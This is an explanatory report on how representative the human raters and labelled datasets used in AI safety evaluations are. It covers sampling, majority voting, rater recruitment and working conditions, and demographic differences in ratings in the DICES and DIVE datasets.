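# Representativeness of human raters and labelled data in AI safety evaluations

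## What does it mean for labelled data, or the people who label it, to be representative?

Most AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and developers test them on more examples of the same kind. A radiologist marks an X-ray as showing pneumonia or not. A worker on an online platform reads a chatbot's answer and marks it safe or unsafe. These labels stand in for something larger, such as all the patients a hospital will scan or the opinions of everyone the chatbot affects. Representativeness is how closely a sample matches the population it stands for (the target population) in the respects that affect the result. The idea is old. Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed in 1895 to survey an approximate miniature of the population when others wanted a full count, and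 that some of his colleagues thought the proposal dangerous. Labelled data make the problem harder because they involve a sample of cases as well as a sample of judges.

### One item, from collection to score

An item is one thing to be judged, such as a conversation in which a user asks a chatbot how many painkillers are safe after drinking, and the chatbot answers. Someone first chooses this conversation, perhaps from user logs, or writes the question to provoke a bad answer. Five raters (the people who label items) then read the conversation and label it according to written instructions. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, raters choose among Safe, Unsafe and Unsure. If three of the five raters pick Unsafe and two pick Safe, many teams take a majority vote, which reduces the five labels to the most common one. "Unsafe" becomes the reference label, which the team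 uses to score a system, and the score doesn't show that two of the five raters disagreed.

People often call the reference label ground truth, but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes a "silver label", which is the result of a vote, from a "gold label", which a team treats as the truth, usually because an expert supplied it. The paper is based on a review of 132 publications on labelling and interviews with ten researchers who do it. It also reports that teams rarely document choices such as which items to collect or whether to merge the labels at all.

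Developers can use the labelled item to train a system, such as a safety filter, or to test it. If the filter let the painkiller answer through, training on the item pushes the filter's output towards "Unsafe". An unrepresentative training set therefore changes what the system does. Developers hold test items back from training and use them only to measure the filter's accuracy, which is the share of test items on which its output matches the reference label. If the test set is unrepresentative, it changes what people believe about the system.

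Developers often create training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection, so a flaw in that collection can go unnoticed. Chasalow and Levy point out that a random split makes each part representative of the original dataset, which may still be very different from the setting where the system will be used. For example, a filter trained on one group's views can score very well when tested on more of that group's views.

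### The cases and the judges

The DIVE dataset, introduced in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), clearly shows both samples, the cases and the judges. The cases came from more than 6,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image that participants in a public challenge had submitted as unsafe. Five policy raters, trained to apply a company's written safety rules, had already labelled each pair. The researchers kept 1,000 pairs, giving priority to those on which opinion was most evenly split. The final sample of judges was 637 men and women from three age groups and five ethnic groups.

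Both choices suit a study of disagreement, but they limit what anyone can conclude from the results. The share of DIVE images that raters find harmful does not estimate how often an image generator produces harmful images for ordinary users, because the team sought out contested images.

Representative raters can still be given an unrepresentative set of answers to judge. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models to the same prompts. People wanted answers to express a much wider range of values than the models' answers did. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from a model contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. Even a perfectly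 representative pool of raters choosing among those four answers cannot record a preference for an answer that is missing.

In medical imaging, a skewed collection of X-rays is a skewed sample of patients, so the main concern is whether the cases are representative. With chatbots and image generators, the concern is at least as much about whether the raters are representative.

### Three meanings of the word

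In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted the uses of "representative sample" into six categories. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) added two categories and applied the list to 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. Ten of the papers simply asserted that their data were representative.

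In one sense of the word, called the miniature, a sample is representative if each group has the same share of it as of the population. Fifteen of the 108 papers used this sense. Another 66 used a second sense, coverage, which requires only that every relevant group be present, whatever its share. Most analysis needs more than presence, because a group has to be large enough to support conclusions about it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes the same distinction for the people whose choices between answers are used to train a chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It calls a pool of raters diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if it roughly matches the actual population.

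In a third sense, a sample is representative if it matches the population on whatever affects the result. Chasalow and Levy repeat a teaching example in which someone wants the average length of a group's right arms and already knows the length of everyone's left arm. Measuring the right arms of a few people whose left arms are close to the average will give a good answer, even if those people are unusual in income or hair colour, because left and right arm lengths are closely correlated. The method fails when the known trait has little to do with the unknown one, and for safety judgements it takes evidence to find out which traits matter.

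A sample also cannot match a population on every trait. DIVE's three traits (two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups) make 30 combinations. Adding four levels of education would make 120, with about five of DIVE's 637 raters in each.

DIVE's rater pool is balanced rather than proportional. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for every demographic combination, so each ethnic group supplies about a fifth of the raters. This is a good design for comparing groups because it includes enough people from small ones. A proportional pool of 500 would hold only ten members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, and an estimate near 50% from ten people has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin is about 10 points. But a plain average over the balanced pool describes a population with five ethnic groups of equal size, unlike that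 of the United States or Britain.

Surveys and machine learning tend to need different samples. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), explains that a survey estimates a quantity in a population, so it needs groups in their true proportions, while a model has to learn a pattern, so its developers oversample rare groups. Either approach is reasonable for its own purpose, but it is a mistake to collect data for training a model and then report a percentage from them as if it were a population estimate.

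### How the mix of raters sets the measured rate

The effect of a pool's make-up on a reported percentage is simple arithmetic:

$$\text{measured rate} = \sum_{g} \left(\text{group } g\text{'s share of the pool}\right) \times \left(\text{group } g\text{'s rate}\right)$$

Suppose group A calls 20% of a chatbot's answers unsafe and group B calls 60% of the same answers unsafe. The average unsafe rate would be 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40% for a pool of raters that is half A and half B, but about 33% for a pool that is two-thirds A. A company that switched from the first pool to the second between releases could report a safety improvement of about seven percentage points even if the chatbot had not changed.

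With two groups, the gap between the rate a pool reports and the rate the target population would give is the error in group B's share multiplied by the difference between the groups' rates. In the example, that is one-sixth times 40 percentage points, or 6.7 points. If the groups have the same average rate, the overall rate will be right even when the shares are badly wrong. This matches the third meaning of representative, in which a mismatch matters only on traits that are correlated with the answer. The formula also applies to the cases in a test set. If a diagnostic system is more accurate for one group of patients than for another, its overall accuracy depends on each group's share of the test set.

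Representativeness depends on each group's share of the labels, which can differ from its share of the raters because a few raters can supply a great many labels. In the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues later collected, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

Majority voting is the other complication, because the formula describes the average of individual labels, and voting does not average groups in proportion to their size. Suppose that each A rater has a 20% chance of calling any answer unsafe, that each B rater has a 60% chance, and that three random raters vote on every answer. Averaging individual labels gives 40% unsafe for the half-and-half pool and 33% for the pool that is two-thirds A. Majority voting lowers these figures to 35% and 26%, which widens the gap from about seven points to nine. With a very large panel, almost no answers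 would be voted unsafe in either pool, since the "unsafe" side would nearly always be the minority. Real answers differ from one another, so the effect will usually be milder.

### Where the shares go wrong

Survey researchers call their standard list of the ways a survey can miss its target "total survey error". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises it as errors of representation (coverage, sampling, non-response) and errors of measurement. Each kind of error has a counterpart in labelling, both for the people who label and for the cases they label.

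| Error | In a survey | Among raters | Among items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Some people are on no list the researcher can use | People outside the platform, or who cannot read the instructions | Patients who never reach the hospital that supplies the scans |
| Sampling | The people selected differ from the rest of the list | A handful of raters per item | Items that a team picked because they are contested |
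| Non-response | Selected people do not answer | Raters who decline, quit or fail a check | Patients who refuse consent, records that owners withhold |
| Measurement | The answer misstates the fact or opinion | Vague instructions, fatigue, carelessness | A blurred scan, a conversation without its context |

Zhang and colleagues ran into several of these problems at once. They wanted raters who matched the users of generative AI in each of five countries by age, gender, education and ethnicity, and they gave the recruiting company targets. The final pool differed significantly from those targets. All the instructions were in English and the company screened for some proficiency, so people who speak no English were excluded, which is a coverage error. The team also removed more than 350 raters who failed quality checks. The remaining raters presumably labelled more carefully, but the removals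 may also have changed the mix of people the labels came from.

Non-response can be high even among people who have just completed another online task. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), researchers invited 3,187 people who had completed a short survey to a paid labelling task a week later, and 1,230 (39%) completed it.

A low response rate biases a result only when people's likelihood of taking part is correlated with their answers, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain in *Position*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from surveys. For example, a survey about health insurance handed out in doctors' waiting rooms will overstate how many people are insured, because insured people are more likely to be there. In their labelling example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also quicker to see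 a violation. If the researchers know which traits are responsible, post-stratification (weighting groups so that their shares match the target population) can remove some of the bias.

Measurement error can arise even when the raters are perfectly representative. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report an experiment that presented the same labelling task in five screen designs. Depending on the design, raters marked between 52% and 59% of tweets as offensive and between 27% and 34% as hate speech. Both seven-point spreads came from the layout of the task, and they are as large as the spread in the worked example above.

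According to *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), it takes dozens of raters, if not hundreds, to capture how beliefs about one item are distributed in a population. Large labelling projects typically use about three. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter respond that training data need not reflect the population on every item, as long as the dataset as a whole represents its views. This seems right for training, but it helps less with a test that reports a verdict on each item, because each verdict then depends on only about three people's votes.

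### Agreement, accuracy and outside facts

Three measures recur in this subject. Inter-rater reliability is agreement among raters beyond what chance would produce, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It corrects for chance because two raters who each mark a random 90% of items as safe will agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, so a system that flags 80 of 100 cancers has a sensitivity of 80%. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of scans a 70% chance of showing disease, about 70% of them will.

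Sensitivity and calibration are both measured against a reference label, so they are only as good as that label. Inter-rater reliability does not need one, which is partly why teams like it, but Harvey and colleagues stress that agreement does not prove that raters are correct. Raters can all misread the instructions in the same way or share a blind spot. Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The DIVE team chose images that were likely to divide people, and reliability was 0.24, which could reflect careless raters or real differences of opinion.

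How to read disagreement depends on whether there is a fact behind the label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate two models. In one, each item $j$ has a single true label $\mu_j$, and raters miss it because the item is hard, because of their own stable habits, or through a passing lapse. In the other, rater $i$ has a truth of their own,

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij},$$

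where $\delta_{ij}$ is a lasting difference in how that person reads the item. Rater $i$ can still slip, but only by departing from their own view.

The choice between the models changes what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues tried both on 500 pairs of sentences, for which four raters had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first and had reviewed the labels two months later. When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, and raters differed little. When they instead used each rater's own later verdict, ambiguity no longer raised the odds of error, and raters differed a lot. These results call for some caution because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the labelling patterns themselves, which inflates the ninefold figure, and because four raters are few for estimating how much raters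 vary.

Medical imaging is closer to the first model. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour. If it was, the radiologists who judged it harmless were wrong, however well their panel represented the public. Often nobody has done a biopsy and the reference label is one radiologist's reading, but there is still a fact about whether the shadow was a tumour, and somebody could in principle find it out.

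Safety rating is mostly closer to the second, though it has factual parts. A pharmacist can settle whether the dose in the painkiller conversation is dangerous. But there is no equivalent of a biopsy for deciding whether the chatbot should have answered at all, or whether a generated image demeans a religion. For those questions, the reference label is the opinion of whoever was in the rater pool, and people disagree about whose opinion it should be.

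## Who rates AI systems, and how much is known about them?

Developers get ratings from gig workers, contractors, professionals, their own users and people whom researchers recruit for a single study. Each route brings in different people, and the tests that raters must pass change the mix further. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media.

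### How people become raters

On a crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a client posts a batch of small tasks and workers choose which ones to do. The raters on any one task are therefore whoever was online, noticed it and thought the pay was worth their time. ICCR's *Exploitation of data workers* contrasts these platforms with outsourcing firms, whose contractors work in an office under managers. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that researchers who surveyed more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe found many highly educated people, often migrants or people who were also caring for relatives.

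Large developers also buy ratings from data firms such as Scale AI and Mercor, which hire the raters. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, they summarise what the user wanted and score several replies from one to seven. The instructions steer them towards less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. This makes them partly policy raters, since even someone who enjoys emojis is presumably meant to mark them down. Even if the contractors matched the public perfectly, their scores would be evidence of how well a reply follows OpenAI's rules, and only weak evidence of what the public would like.

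A developer that changes supplier may suddenly have different raters, which could change the safety scores it reports. After Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with the firm, which it said it had been winding down for months. Google reportedly planned to leave too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

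Recruitment of subject experts is more targeted. Mercor pays doctors and lawyers to train models, and OpenAI has reportedly worked with music students and former investment bankers, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, according to a Wired report that Slashdot summarised. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports that a recruiter for the data firm Outlier messaged a recent journalism graduate who had never heard of the company. Another graduate, in Canada, spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work before becoming a trainer at xAI, according to Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. These are anecdotes, but experts with secure, well-paid jobs have less reason to take such work, so data "labelled by journalists"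 may often come from people at the start of their careers.

Users also become raters when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better. Nobody recruits or screens them, so the pool is whoever chooses to respond. This group probably overrepresents heavy users and people with strong feelings about the answer.

Researchers have the most control over who the raters are when they recruit members of the public for a study, because they can set quotas for age, gender or country. DIVE and PRISM (a dataset of people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations) both recruited raters from the public. But a quota for women over 50 is filled by women who sign up for paid online studies, and they may differ from other women their age.

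### Tests that select for agreement

Some screening questions have a right answer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) gave each online worker 15 real tasks and three screening questions, such as how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry". Such questions mainly remove careless people, along with some who struggle with English or arithmetic.

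Other tests compare a rater's judgement with someone else's. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes how its researchers chose contractors from Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers labelled a set of texts for sensitive content, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political or judgemental text. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with their labels, and compared candidates' rankings of model answers with their own. OpenAI reasonably wanted people who would notice sensitive content, but a candidate can fail such a test through carelessness or an honest difference of opinion.

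For example, suppose that equal numbers of applicants come from groups A and B, and that they must match the researchers on at least eight of ten items. If members of A have an 85% chance of matching on each item, and members of B have a 70% chance because they see some of the content differently, 82% of A's applicants would pass but only 38% of B's. About two-thirds of those who pass would then be from A. With the unsafe rates used earlier (20% for A and 60% for B), the measured rate would fall from 40% to about 33%. It would fall further if the B members who pass are those who think most like the researchers.

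Testing raters only on uncontested items can reduce this problem. For OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed real work with benchmark items on which several trusted raters had agreed, and scored its freelancers on the benchmark items. This method doesn't penalize freelancers for unusual views on divisive items, but it builds any blind spot the trusted raters share into the test.

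### Pay, time limits and instructions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) reports raters' own accounts of the job. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) is the Google workforce's branch of the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union, and TechEquity is a campaign group. The two organisations piloted a questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and workers' networks between April and July 2025. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents.

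The 160 respondents were not a random sample. People who follow the union's posts, or are angry enough about their job to answer questions about it, were more likely to take part, and the union is trying to organise these workers. The percentages therefore can't be read as estimates for American raters in general. The descriptions of how the work is set up are more useful because they show how particular errors get into labels.

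Among respondents who gave their gender, 52% were women and 39% men. Among those who gave their ethnicity, 80% were White and 8% Black. About a third (34%) reported a disability, and some interviewees said that they or their colleagues could manage only remote, flexible work. A pool balanced on age, gender and ethnicity could still be unrepresentative on traits such as disability.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. But one reviewer on Project Lily earned more than $50 an hour, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

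Employers set target times for 69% of the respondents, and more than half of them said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A contractor for the firm Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could last three hours. Someone who has watched only five minutes can easily miss a violation but is unlikely to invent one. This time pressure therefore biases labels towards "safe", and adding more raters under the same pressure won't correct the bias.

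Instructions were another common complaint. Only 14% of respondents said that the standards for keeping their job were completely clear, and a fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession. Labels from one project may therefore follow different rules depending on when they were made. In the same survey, 46% of respondents said that they were given tasks for which they lacked adequate training several times a week or more. The union says that 87% are "regularly" given such tasks, but that figure includes everyone who did not answer "never".

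Thirty-one percent had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months and never learned why. Raters who depend on the income and don't know what their employer is checking have a reason to give the answer they think it expects, even when they disagree.

### When the rater asks a chatbot

Cox's investigation of 22 September 2026 gives reason to doubt that human labels always come from a person who read the item and formed a view, as most uses of them assume. Internal guidance for work on OpenAI's models forbids contractors to use AI and tells those who check others' work not to rely on AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Checkers instead look for repetitive wording, characteristic punctuation and very fast work. Two of the three contractors Cox interviewed about OpenAI said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one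 said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

The documents and interviews show that the practice exists and worries managers, but not how common it is. Dismissals are a poor guide to its frequency because some people are not caught. According to HuffPost Greece, one AI trainer told New Scientist that only careless people get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual giveaways.

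The closest available estimates of how often raters use AI come from surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two crowd platforms in July and August 2025, open only to US residents with an approval rating above 98%. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. When they blocked copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses were irrelevant or answered open questions with only "yes" or "no".

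These figures don't carry over directly to rating. The samples are small, and participants had to write text, whereas many ratings need only a click, which leaves no pasted text to detect. But approval ratings are commonly used to screen participants, and here the same threshold let in two very different groups. Xu and Malkin also found that flagged participants held different opinions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. That difference can't be attributed to the chatbots, because about 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific.

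Labels that raters copy from a chatbot are especially harmful when the final label is decided by majority vote. Suppose that each of five raters independently has a 40% chance of calling an answer unsafe. The majority will then call it unsafe 32% of the time. If two of the five instead copy from a chatbot that labels the answer safe, the majority will call it unsafe only when all three of the others do, which happens 6% of the time. Copying also tends to raise measured agreement, because the two copied labels always match. The dataset still lists the ages and nationalities of all five raters, although only three gave their own judgment.

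Employers can also arrange for raters to use AI. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, said in an interview cited by the union that supervisors told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own chatbot, instead of spending an hour on research. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested a milder version, in which crowd workers saw labels suggested by a language model before choosing their own. According to a Hindustan Times column, the suggestions didn't make people faster, but they raised their confidence and pulled their labels towards the model's. The model also scored higher when the researchers measured it against those labels. If a company checks its chatbot against labels from people who consulted that chatbot, it is partly comparing the chatbot with itself.

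Some human labels don't reflect the rater's judgement. A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. If 80% of attentive raters prefer one of two answers and 20% of all raters choose at random, the recorded preference falls to 74%. If that 20% always choose the answer they like less, it falls to 68%.

If a chatbot supplied 90% of the labels in a test set, its labels would decide nearly every majority vote, even though 10% human data may be enough to keep models from deteriorating in training. Commentators often worry about that deterioration, called model collapse, when models are trained on AI-written material. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that it is a worst case and probably isn't happening, since even 10% human data is enough to prevent it.

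### What laboratories and researchers disclose

OpenAI published some early information about its raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), it ran a voluntary, anonymous survey of them. The 21 who replied covered a range of ages, ethnicities and nationalities but were more likely to be White and American. The paper argued that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the raters should include members of the groups the model will affect. The 2022 InstructGPT paper named the suppliers of its raters, explained the selection tests and described the items, at least 96% of which were in English.

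Much of the recent detail about OpenAI's raters has come from leaks. After the Project Lily story, OpenAI pointed 404 Media to a web page saying that people may review content to "improve model performance", IBTimes Australia reports. This statement does not identify the reviewers. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, and The Insider reports that this covers only users who have switched on a privacy setting. OpenAI's equivalent setting is on by default for its consumer plans. The difference affects which conversations get rated, because people who choose to share their chats may talk about different things from people who never opened the settings menu.

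A precise count of judgements can reveal little about the people who made them. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a Google Research study (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), ten people chose the better course of action in each of 2,262 scenarios. These 22,620 judgements could in principle come from ten people or from thousands.

Academic papers are easier to check systematically. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers that used people to evaluate long passages of AI-written text, all from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. They gave a paper credit for a point if it included any information on it, however little.

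| What the paper reports | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any demographic information about them | 71% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |

The 71% is less impressive than it looks because it includes papers that mentioned only that their raters were students or had a degree. Of the papers that gave any such information, 12% reported gender and 9% country of residence, or roughly 9% and 6% of all 284 papers. The most common number of raters was three. In 13% of the papers that described their raters, some raters were the paper's own authors. *LongEval* (2023) had earlier examined 44 papers on summarising long texts, of which 12 reported agreement between raters and 11 gave no details about the type of rater. The two sets of papers differ too much to show a trend.

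These counts cover academic research, so they don't measure what AI companies record internally. Only 26 of the 284 papers dealt with safety or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The counts are relevant to automated evaluation because half of the papers used a language model as a judge, and researchers often check such a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human raters for this check.

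## How much do safety judgements differ between groups of raters?

Most safety datasets have too few raters per item to measure how much groups of raters differ. Researchers based mainly at Google have built two exceptions, DICES and DIVE. DICES has at least 60 raters for each chatbot conversation, and DIVE has about 32 ratings for each image. In both, the differences between groups are modest on average but sometimes large on a single item.

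### Conversations with a hundred raters each

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) drew two sets of conversations from about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. For the larger set of 990 conversations, 173 raters in the United States and India each labelled a part, which gave every conversation 60 to 70 ratings. For the smaller set, 123 American raters each labelled all 350 conversations, so differences between groups of these raters can't be due to one group getting worse conversations.

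Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any of them made the rater's vote "unsafe". Just over 60% of the votes were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

The team then dropped 19 of the 123 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, which left 57 of the original 62 women and 47 of the 61 men. Many of the 19 were probably careless. But *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a statistical analysis of both sets, reports that raters were also reviewed if they disagreed with others unusually often. Like the entry tests that reward agreement, this check can make groups look more alike than they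 are.

### The "lynching tree" conversation

In one DICES conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more alert to the reference.

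With groups this small, the gap of 34 percentage points has a margin of error of about 27 points. The researchers also presumably picked this conversation because it was striking. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

A difference like this can decide the reference label. Suppose that a team draws three raters at random from a group in which 36% would say "unsafe", and that they vote independently. The chance that at least two of them say "unsafe" is

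$$3(0.36)^2(0.64) + (0.36)^3 \approx 0.30.$$

For a group in which 70% would say "unsafe", the same calculation gives 78%. The conversation would therefore usually enter the dataset as safe if the raters were White and as unsafe if they were Black. Hiring more raters from the same group widens the gap, and with five votes the two figures become 25% and 84%. If the pool is half White and half Black, three votes produce "unsafe" about 54% of the time. In *Intersectionality in AI Safety*, a later version of the analysis, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) also point out that the "correct" answer for this example could depend on the racial make-up of the pool.

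The gaps between other groups were smaller. About 61% of women and 55% of men called the reply unsafe. By age, about 67% of the oldest group (Generation X and older) and 55% of the youngest (Generation Z) did.

### Why race and gender appear mainly in combination

A single conversation can't show whether a group is generally stricter. For that, Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations, with 101,286 ratings from 252 people. A simple comparison of percentages would treat each rating as a separate piece of evidence. But someone who calls nearly everything unsafe contributes hundreds of "unsafe" ratings, and if that person is one of ten in a group, the whole group will look strict. The researchers therefore used a multilevel model, which gives every rater and every conversation a baseline of its own. In simplified form, the tendency of rater $i$ to call conversation $j$ unsafe is

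$$\alpha + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how strict that rater is in general, $\gamma_j$ is how bad that conversation looks to people in general, and each $X$ records a trait such as gender or age group. The $\beta$ values then estimate how much each trait adds. In a second version, the researchers let the effect of ethnicity depend on gender, age and education.

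Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were substantially more likely than White men or White women to give an answer other than "safe".

The effects of single traits look weak partly because opposite differences cancel out. Among White and South Asian raters, women reported more problems than men, but among East Asian raters, women reported fewer. Suppose that South Asian women call 45% of conversations unsafe and South Asian men 25%, while East Asian women call 25% unsafe and East Asian men 45%. If the four groups are the same size, women and men both average 35%, and so do the two ethnic groups. Comparing one trait at a time would show no difference, even though women and men differ by 20 points within each ethnic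 group.

The other part of the explanation is that when a model includes combinations of variables, its estimate for ethnicity "alone" describes only a reference group. Here that group was men rating in one phase of the data collection. The claim that ethnicity matters little on its own is therefore closer to saying that men of different ethnicities gave similar ratings.

There are three further reasons to treat these findings with care. First, allowing for combinations hardly improved the model's predictions across the whole dataset, so combinations matter more for particular groups than for the average rating. Second, the category "South Asian" mixes ethnicity with country, because many of these raters were in India, and a South Asian woman in Delhi may differ from one in Chicago. Third, some groups were tiny, and only ten raters were Indigenous. Their estimated chance of saying "unsafe"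 rises from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.1 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7, which includes no difference.

Age had a clearer effect of its own. According to the paper's charts and discussion, younger raters called more conversations unsafe, although one passage in its results describes the opposite. An average pattern can also reverse on a single item, as with the lynching-tree conversation, which older raters flagged more often.

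### Images, and harm to whom

DIVE represents small groups much better, because its 30 demographic combinations are about equal in size. Each rater scored about 50 images, shown with their prompts, from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Rastogi and colleagues recruited the raters in the United States and Britain from people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content. The pool therefore leaves out people who avoid such content, and they might well have given the highest scores.

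The researchers express the gaps as the probability that a member of one group gives a higher score than a member of another, so 0.5 means no difference. Their comparison adjusts for the raters' other traits and the topic of the image.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Generation Z above Generation X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

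All of these differences are statistically significant, but mostly because there are almost 32,000 responses. A probability of 0.503 means the difference is negligible, so age, the strongest single trait in DICES, has almost no overall effect here. Even at 0.57, the two groups' scores overlap heavily. Black raters' average score for harm to themselves was 1.20, and White raters' was 0.77.

The table's second column comes from a separate question about how harmful other people would find the image. The gaps in average scores are smaller for that question, falling from 0.43 to 0.20 between Black and White raters and from 0.23 to 0.09 between women and men, possibly because raters asked about others are all trying to guess the views of roughly the same public. A company that asks raters whether others would find an image harmful will record less disagreement between groups than one that asks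 whether they find it harmful themselves, even with the same people and the same images.

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the two questions using the same raters. Every group thought others would find the images more harmful than they did themselves. On average, ratings of harm to others exceeded ratings of harm to themselves by 0.34 points among White raters and 0.14 among Black raters, and by 0.36 among men and 0.22 among women.

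Wang and colleagues tested whether women and non-White raters judged differently only because they felt more personally affected by the many images of people like them. They compared women with men again after removing the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs, and White with non-White raters again after removing the 200 pairs about race and nationality. Both differences stayed almost the same, which counts against that explanation but leaves open whether the demographic traits themselves cause the differences.

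The raters' 5,372 comments also show that they interpreted "harm" more broadly than instructed. Some found a badly drawn face disturbing or took the distortion as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, and remarked that a racist prompt had produced a harmless image. A gap in harm scores between groups may therefore partly reflect different reactions to poor image quality.

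### Do members of a group agree with one another?

Two groups can have the same average score and still disagree about which items are harmful. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, therefore proposed a measure called the group association index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{agreement among members of the group}}{\text{agreement between members and outsiders}}$$

Both parts of the index measure agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Above 1, members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and below 1 the reverse is true. To judge whether a value could be a coincidence, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among the raters and checked how often random groups produced a value as extreme.

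In the smaller DICES set, agreement among White men was 0.218 and their agreement with everyone else was 0.173, so their index was 1.26. They agreed with one another largely because they tended to say "safe", by a ratio of nearly three to one, so a high index does not mean that a group is strict. At the other extreme, Asian women had an index of 0.54 (0.073 divided by 0.134). They agreed with one another less than with everyone else, so the answers of one or two Asian women would be a poor guide to the views of the group.

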